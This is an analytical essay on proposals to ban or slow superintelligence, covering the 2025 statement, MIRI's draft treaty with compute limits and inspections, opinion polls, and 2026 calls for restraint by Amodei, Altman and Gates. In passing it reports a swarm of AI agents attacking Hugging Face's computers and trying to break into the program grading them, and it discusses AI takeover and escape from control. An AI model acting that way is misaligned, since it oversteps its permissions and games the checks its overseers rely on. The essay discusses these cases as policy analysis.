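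This reverses Wilson's burden of proof. He would have let research continue until experts agreed that there was cause for concern, whereas the statement's signatories want superintelligence banned until scientists agree that it is safe. They do not say how broad the consensus must be or who would measure public support. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after they were met.

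The institute's definitions also differ. The statement's preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release uses "most". Legislators would have to choose one, and the press release's definition would apply sooner.

The press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell as supporters, along with five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Supporters from politics include Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. The institute's website now dates the press release to March 2026.

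According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement attracted a broader group of signatories than any previous open letter on AI safety. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The press release names none of the company heads who signed the centre's 2023 extinction statement.

The Future of Life Institute's poll *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults opposed developing superhuman AI before someone had shown it to be safe. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." This overstates the result because it counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent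 of the race, presumably including people with no opinion.

The public also seems to doubt that a ban would work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, but a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI.

A later poll suggests that the wording matters a good deal. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, in which a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no restrictions. Both results can be right, since someone who mainly wants AI to be safe can agree that nobody should build superintelligence until it is, and still reject a "ban" when a pollster offers safe deployment as an alternative.

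### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shows how the statement's prohibition might look in law. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No regulator could safely test for that, so the agreement would limit training, chips and research. Parties would assume that anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

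| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Ban |

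By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using those models, partly because many are free to download and nobody could recall them.

Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors would check that nobody was using it for forbidden training. Private owners could keep their chips. Scher and colleagues chose the number so that a cluster just under the limit could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. (They assume lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed.)

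The restrictions on research are the most radical part of the proposal. They cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, decentralised training that could escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international office would classify each restricted line of work as controlled or prohibited. Controlled work could continue under monitoring, but states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Joy never specified which knowledge he wanted to limit, and this list is the closest anyone has come to doing so.

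To check compliance, inspectors could monitor data centres with cameras, measure their power consumption and rerun samples of the work operators declared. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in sensitive fields, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

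The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, and each would have a veto. Members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, but they could not annex territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), and once strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project are in place. The right to withdraw would be very weak, presumably by design. A country could leave at 12 months' notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and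 the others could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### Would the work move abroad?

Scher and colleagues largely accept Hughes's objection and try to address it in their proposal. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. They would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any country outside the agreement. A researcher who moved to such a country to escape the ban would struggle to find chips to train a large model on.

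This is a good answer for most countries, but only if the two leading powers have already agreed. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither power was worried enough in mid-2025 to consider a halt. The researchers hope leaders will change their minds once they understand the danger.

Dean Ball's objection to the statement is harder to answer, because it applies even if a ban succeeds. Ball is a think-tank fellow who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*. The blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, describes Ball's view in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By his account, Ball thinks companies will build superintelligence as soon as they can unless there is global coordination, but that an organisation strong enough to stop them would have "essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, then a White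 House adviser on AI, endorsed this view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

Zvi pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence should barely affect the industry for years. This is a fair defense of the statement but not of the MIRI draft, which would immediately prohibit training runs smaller than some that companies have already completed. Krishnan's label is much closer to the truth for the draft than for the statement, but it is still unfair, since people could go on using existing AI systems.

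The draft also partly justifies Ball's fear. The United States and China could check each other with their vetoes, but other countries would have almost no control. They could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and two governments could change the rules for everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a race might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, which they doubt. Still, anyone who thinks control is plausible has good reason to ask who would have it.

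### The line between safe and dangerous research

Regulators can draw a clear, if arbitrary, line for training runs by counting operations, but they have no comparable way to draw one for ideas. Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. They would encourage work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it did not improve general abilities.

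Researchers often cannot tell in advance which kind of work they are doing. A team at Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. An official who read the team's plans in 2016 might well have classified them as applied research.

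Under the draft, each country would set up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. This might work for a chemist who comes across a new poison, but a training method can be a few lines of code that a whole team already knows by heart. Hughes's objection to the ban on research therefore remains strong, although limits on computation largely answer it for training.

Ball had a related objection to the phrase "until proven safe" in the statement. He told the writer Scott Alexander, who had defended the statement, that he would have stayed silent if it had opposed superintelligence forever, but he could not see how existing research could continue under the "until proven safe" rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the phrase was there to reassure people like Ball. Zvi doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence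 safe and thought the practical aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Ball has a point that scientists may need experience with very capable systems before they can agree that superintelligence is safe, and a strict ban would deny them that experience. They could still study existing models, which is enough for a lot of alignment research, but the lessons might not carry over to more capable systems. A commenter on Zvi's post asked whether any technology had ever had both scientific consensus and public support before its release. New medicines come fairly close, since regulators demand evidence before a company can sell one. But a company can first test a medicine on a few volunteers, and superintelligence may have no equivalent of a small trial.

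### Catching cheats

The old fear that anyone could build AGI in secret is much less plausible now, as long as AGI needs a large data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult to find fewer than 100. But they set the legal limit at 16, so someone could go well over it without much risk of detection.

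By the draft's own figures, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 12 days to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. Training at that scale would probably not produce a superintelligence on its own, because several existing models used more operations, and the same chips would need over three years to reach 10²⁶. The draft's safety margin therefore comes mainly from its very low limits, which will protect people as long as training methods do not improve too much.

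The inspections also have a weakness: the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. They would probably rely on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other, as they do now. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI systems could act as inspectors and disclose only violations. This might make governments more willing to open their military sites, if both sides could be sure what the inspector was programmed to disclose.

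Secret research would be much harder to detect than secret training. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different approach to AI, and that the agreement would not survive if they succeeded. They hope that most researchers will obey the law, and they want governments to pay some of them to do other work. Their best precedent is a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They also cite the American programme that recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War, an odd choice because those engineers went on to build missiles for the United States.

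Goertzel's worry about timing has become more serious. Scher and colleagues have drafted a text in advance so that governments will not have to start from nothing, and they suggest introducing it in stages. But the START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, even though the two countries already agreed on what a warhead was. The draft also depends on controlling how people train AI systems, and it controls how they use them much less. Scher and colleagues thought this was enough in August 2025, because existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That judgement soon became outdated, as companies now delegate part of their research to AI. If inspectors also had to monitor what existing systems were doing, verification would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

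### A popular ban and an unpopular one

Nobody appears to have run a petition or poll on banning AGI research, so there is no figure to compare with the statement's 71,390 signatures. Indirect evidence suggests support is far weaker. Four people put their names to the MIRI draft, and they note that the colleagues who gave them feedback do not necessarily endorse it. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend it only as necessary. PauseAI would consider limits on publishing training algorithms only if counting chips stopped working.

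Many of the statement's supporters want more research of the right kind. Bengio said in the Hardin press release that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that cannot harm people. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" to cure diseases. Such tools are their answer to the objection in the survey that AGI has no substitute, though this answer works better for medicine than for companies that hope to automate most office work. Russell even said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the statement's call for a prohibition, but it shows that some signatories were far from wanting to outlaw a field of study.

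The statement's supporters may have endorsed an aim without a way to achieve it, if Scher and colleagues are right that limits on training are not enough. Tegmark defended the statement's vagueness by comparing it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before calling for a ban. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that people can reasonably state a goal before they have a plan. But a factory inspector could see whether a child was working, and banning child labour did not require suppressing an idea.

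No government is known to have adopted or formally proposed a ban on superintelligence or AGI research by October 2026. Don Beyer signed the statement while serving in the US House of Representatives, but most of the former officials and military leaders whom the institute publicised no longer had the power to act on it.

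## Figures who rejected a halt and later asked for restraint

The heads of the leading AI companies are the people best placed to slow development. Three of them signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the press release for the superintelligence statement names none of the three. Eleven months after that release, in September 2026, two of them, Amodei and Altman, publicly called for a slower pace. Hinton and Gates, who both criticised the pause letter in 2023, had also moved towards restraint since then, and Yudkowsky had moved earlier and much further.

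| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Work out how to build a safe AGI first | Stop before anyone builds superintelligence | Prohibition by treaty |
| Hinton | A pause is pointless if China continues | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
| Gates | The 2023 letter was misguided | AI has crossed several danger lines | Regulation, a tax and jobs reserved for people |
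| Amodei | Slowing down in 2023 made little sense | Safety work needs time to catch up | A slower pace, backed by law |
| Altman | The 2023 letter lacked technical nuance | People must keep control of superintelligence | Capability limits that can rise over time |

### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky began his career trying to build AI and once welcomed a future alongside superintelligence, according to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. Soares joined MIRI to help make "friendly" AI. In those years, the institute planned to solve the safety problem before anyone else built AGI.

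In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why he preferred work on friendly AI to a halt. He sorted strategies by whether they needed cooperation from everyone, a majority, or only a small group with enough talent and money. He thought strategies that needed everyone were unworkable because a single defector could ruin them, whereas a small group could work on friendly AI without anyone's permission. Sotala and Yampolskiy later made a very similar objection to relinquishment.

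By 2023 he had given up on the small group. MIRI followed in January 2024, announcing that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and aim for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared to bomb data centres as a last resort, even in a nuclear-armed country, "because otherwise you die".

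Yudkowsky has a reasonable answer to his 2008 argument, though he doesn't present it as one. Frontier training now needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. A halt therefore needs the cooperation of the states that control those factories and can act against the rest, which makes it a strategy of his second kind. This will hold only while training remains expensive.

His change of mind is weaker evidence that a ban is feasible than it may appear. He stopped believing in the alternative, and someone who expects extinction by default will accept a plan that is unlikely to work. Readers who think alignment research is going fairly well do not share that reason for supporting a ban.

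### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers in 2023. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), published three months before the pause letter, she complained that people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it without much thought. She argued that her colleagues imagined only extreme versions, such as a worldwide agreement or a police state. In her view, researchers could decline to do the most dangerous work, companies could publish less, and governments could regulate. Each step might gain some time, and none required everyone to join.

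Grace also listed technologies that people had held back without a world government, including human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and some kinds of medical research. None is as general as AI, but the old objection was that nobody had permanently given up a general-purpose technology, and Grace was asking only for delay. Her examples are good evidence that people often delay even valuable technologies.

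She also challenged the assumption that a country must race if its rival does. The winner of an ordinary arms race at least benefits from winning, but winning a race to AGI may be no better than losing if whoever builds AGI is likely to lose control of it.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for racing to build AGI depends on how a country values its rival's victory. Suppose it values winning at 1, its rival's victory at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If it stays out of the race, its rival builds AGI with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, but haste raises the chance of catastrophe to q. Racing is then worth (1 − q) × 0.75, so it is the better choice only if q is below 40 per cent. A country that values its rival's victory at just 0.1 should race unless q is above about 84 per cent. Politicians who describe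 a rival's lead as the worst possible outcome therefore imply that they would accept an enormous risk to prevent it.

### Hinton and Gates

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to warn about AI, but he did not support the pause letter. He told NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. By then he had already shortened his forecasts, saying he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

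In October 2025 he signed the superintelligence statement. This isn't a complete reversal, since someone can think it futile for American companies to stop alone and still want every country to prohibit superintelligence. He also argued that year that governments would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover because none of them wants one, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war. This partly answers his own objection. But a shared interest gives governments a motive to agree only if their leaders believe a takeover is possible, and it doesn't give them a way to catch a country that cheats.

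Gates also criticised the letter in 2023, asking who was supposed to stop and whether every country would agree to. At the time he compared the excitement of AI to the arrival of the internet or the personal computer, according to CzechCrunch's *Miliardář Bill Gates bije na poplach kvůli AI*. He still signed the extinction statement in May 2023.

Bill Gates published his long essay on 26 August 2026. SMARTmania's *Bill Gates chce zdanit AI a roboty* lists the lines he thought the industry had once promised not to cross and was now crossing: easier biological weapons, easier cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, mass loss of jobs, and loss of control. He wrote that nobody wanted to slow down first because everyone was waiting for a competitor to do it. He said he was speaking up because AI had improved far more than he expected. In a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia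 Inquirer, he said that only three demonstrations had ever stunned him. He said the latest was Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which he considered better than himself "in a meaningful sense".

Newspapers correctly reported that Gates wanted bans. The main one, "Human Reserved", would keep AI out of certain jobs, either because people should do them (a robot should not tell a patient that an illness is incurable) or because the workers are too old to retrain. He also wanted a tax on robots and on tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI. Neither the ban nor the tax would stop anyone from training a more powerful model, though the newspaper reports could easily give that impression. He came closest to restricting development when he demanded mandatory reviews of any system that could help someone design a pandemic, and international agreements to monitor and restrict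 extreme risks. He dismissed the voluntary measures that the White House and the industry were preparing: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?"

Inc. Russia reports that Gates would support a convincing plan for a global slowdown but doubts that anyone could carry it out, given economic and geopolitical competition. He had much the same doubt about feasibility in 2023, but he has since changed his mind about the danger. He now regrets that restriction is hard, whereas he once questioned its purpose.

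### Amodei's slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei called the arrival of very powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His request at the time was mild, as he said transparency legislation was the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he was comparing slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). That month Anthropic also proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, though the magazine article *AI and Its Discontents* (Dispatches, 2026) dismissed the proposal as "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse".

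In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, working together on a test, had attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

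He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

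Amodei still thinks the pause campaigners of 2023 were wrong. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This argument has some force when applied to experiments, although Anthropic's researchers published a good deal of alignment work on the models of that period. It is much weaker when applied to institutions. The 2023 letter called for developers to use the pause to agree on safety protocols and independent audits. Amodei now wants evaluators, common standards and new laws, and he complains about how long laws take. People could have started on all of these in 2023 without a powerful model to study.

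He argued that American companies could slow down only by the size of their lead over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would leave China able to "militarily dominate democracies". This condition limits the plan because the time gained equals the lead, however much the companies slow down. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and cut their speed to a fraction s of normal, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The gap closes by 1 − s months every month, so the Chinese companies draw level after L/(1 − s) months. In that time the American companies make sL/(1 − s) months' worth of normal progress, which is L months less than they would have made at full speed.

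Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty in 2025, they estimated that the United States led China by about six months. Slowing down only as much as that lead allows would give him much less time than he hoped for, unless the lead has grown or China slows down too. He wanted tighter export controls and measures against copying American models, which would help lengthen the lead. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, they would slow down when American companies did, so this calculation would be too pessimistic.

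The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. It also raises a good objection to one of them, a "speed limit" on self-improvement modelled on the SALT treaties. Those treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside might be able to tell the difference, so the proposal depends on China admitting them.

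The same article applies a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. The result depends on the gap between the two sides, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one case, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the model, this ends when the laggard grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply shrinks. If that is right, evidence of danger that persuades Chinese officials may be more useful than another export rule.

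In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei now called for American legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

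That sentence joins two claims that need separate arguments. Zvi asked for them separately in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If so, Amodei and the pause campaigners disagree about feasibility; if not, they disagree about whether developers can make superintelligence safe. Zvi couldn't find an explanation of why Amodei thinks they can, though Amodei did promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

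### Altman's capability limits

Altman had a longer record than most executives of both worrying about superintelligence and building towards it. In April 2023 he said the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. In September 2026 he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to let in evaluators too.

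On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in one respect by calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

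They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

A perplexity threshold has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in present laws. It doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train an equally good predictor with less compute, because the predictor's perplexity is the same. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it up in the same way. Perplexity also misses much of what happens after the first stage of training, when developers teach a model to work through long tasks. And it doesn't measure how many agents a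 company runs together, which was partly why the swarm that alarmed Amodei was dangerous. OpenAI did propose other evaluations alongside perplexity.

The statement's most striking claim is that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Joy could have written the same sentence, but he thought humanity already faced that choice. Altman and Brockman do not specify who would decide whether humanity faces it, or on what evidence.

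### What companies and employees did

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Inc. Russia, the letter called for international mechanisms that could slow the most advanced systems if necessary, but not for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic had proposed something similar in June, but the letter appeared more than a month before Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace.

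Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by mid-August the race looked like a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody overtakes, though there was no formal agreement. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, that the company was moving well over a hundred people to safety, security and related work, and that smaller research projects would continue.

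No company stopped for six months when campaigners asked in 2023, but in 2026 two companies stopped some of their work for weeks without any agreement that their rivals would do the same. This is evidence against the strongest form of the feasibility objection, that competition makes all restraint impossible. It is not much evidence that a long halt would hold, because both companies were ahead, and a leader can pause without losing first place for as long as its lead lasts.

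The promise about evaluators has fared less well. Zvi wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, had not given them everything an employee would see. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He added in an accompanying newsletter that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails because the state can punish a bank. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this objection, since he now wants the arrangement written into law.

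### The continuing opponents

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and minimal regulation as the way to stay ahead. He and his allies also considered the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Stigler's argument would support Trump's position better than his own did, because it explains why a company might ask for rules that do not bankrupt it.

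His main argument depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Bauschard found the same assumption in Amodei's writing about China, where Amodei expects AI systems to be obedient weapons, though elsewhere he fears they will escape control. Bauschard also warned that a large American lead might provoke Beijing to attack before it lost the chance, which is close to de Garis's explanation of why the Terrans would strike first. Trump has not rejected every safeguard. Amodei credits the White House with an incident hotline to China and a voluntary accord that recommends steps similar to his own.

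Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. He had more practical influence in August, when, according to The New Indian Express, he and the heads of Nvidia and SpaceXAI each telephoned Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator. They argued that it would entrench the top three laboratories. That is a fair concern about rules that leading companies help to write, though a company in fourth place would raise it whether or not the rules were good.

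Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, then posted "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This was fairly consistent with his position in 2023, when he signed the pause letter without expecting anyone to agree to it.

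Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has hardly changed his position. In 2023 he mocked the pause letter by imagining the Catholic Church asking for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. In September 2026 he still maintained that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so in his view there is little to slow down. He may be right about the limits of language models, though they have passed many tests that sceptics once thought beyond them. But the attack on Hugging Face did not require human-level intelligence, and Amodei's case for a slower pace depends more on such incidents than on AGI.

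The roboticist Rodney Brooks told The Spectator that talk of superintelligence killing everyone was "crap", and that machines always take much longer to spread than people expect. Self-driving cars, for example, were supposed to be everywhere by 2020. Such delays are good evidence about robots, which someone has to build and deliver, but weaker evidence about software that a company can copy to millions of users in a day.

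David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, made a more practical objection. He said the two leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that legal liability already gave them a reason to prevent harm. The first point is true, and both companies have since acted on it. The second holds for ordinary damage but not for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Joy's plan to make companies insure themselves had the same problem.

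China's response was also hostile. The state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation is partly accurate, since Amodei also asked for tighter export controls in his essay.

### Credit for the early advocates

None of these people is known to have credited Joy, Berglas, McKibben or the other restriction advocates. Amodei wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing AI went "as far back as 2023", which leaves out the earlier advocates. Gates wanted a new international body modelled on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. McKibben had used the ban on CFCs as a precedent 23 years earlier, and Joy had written about international control of nuclear work, but Gates could easily have thought of both examples himself.

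Most of the newcomers avoided the old objection that states cannot permanently give up a general-purpose technology, because they asked for less, such as a six-week delay or a safety audit. Hinton and Yudkowsky want a prohibition, so they still have to answer it. Hinton appeals to a shared interest in survival, and Yudkowsky's colleagues propose chip controls and inspections.

### Why they changed their minds

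New evidence of what AI can do best explains why Gates and Amodei changed their positions. Both named specific things that had surprised or alarmed them, and spoke soon afterwards. Such evidence does not explain Yudkowsky's change well, because he despaired of alignment research before the systems that alarmed the others existed.

Shorter forecasts only partly explain why these figures later asked for restraint. Hinton had already shortened his forecast when he criticised the pause letter, so it had changed his view of the danger but not of a pause. Amodei didn't ask for a slower pace in 2024, when he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

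Karpf argued that Anthropic had a commercial interest in a slowdown, because it was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown tends to preserve companies' relative positions. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but observed that it was not strong enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. The timing suited the company, but it doesn't show that he planned it. Self-interest doesn't explain the positions of Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or Gates, who left Microsoft's board in 2020 and is asking for taxes on the industry that made him rich.

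Advocating restrictions on AI harms a person's reputation less than it once did, but the change has not been steady. Soares told The Spectator that talking about AI safety had seemed "weird" ten or fifteen years earlier. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who supported international bodies with the power to pause AI, still considered using such a power now "way outside the Overton window" (the range of politically acceptable ideas). As late as March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on since 2023. Six months later, the guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how anger about data centres had merged with fear of rogue agents, and how the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson had ended up on the same side.

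The journalist Garrison Lovely has described feeling this pressure himself. While writing a book about the AI industry, he came to think that stopping was the only adequate answer, but he looked for milder proposals because he feared that important people would think him naive. He later decided that his effort to look serious had made him less serious. He changed his mind partly because he read about the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which he credits with helping to turn Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

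His account suggests that some people held back views they already had. If so, the new evidence changed fewer minds than the number of converts in 2026 suggests. His account also helps explain why Joy and Berglas had so few public allies. But it is one man's recollection, and it fits a writer better than it fits Amodei, who says he still opposes a pause and would gain little by hiding support for one from people who already call him a doomer.

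Anthropic's next decision may help distinguish between these explanations. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with its security by January. A longer delay would be hard to explain by commercial interest alone, because Anthropic has new shareholders to answer to and OpenAI is close behind.
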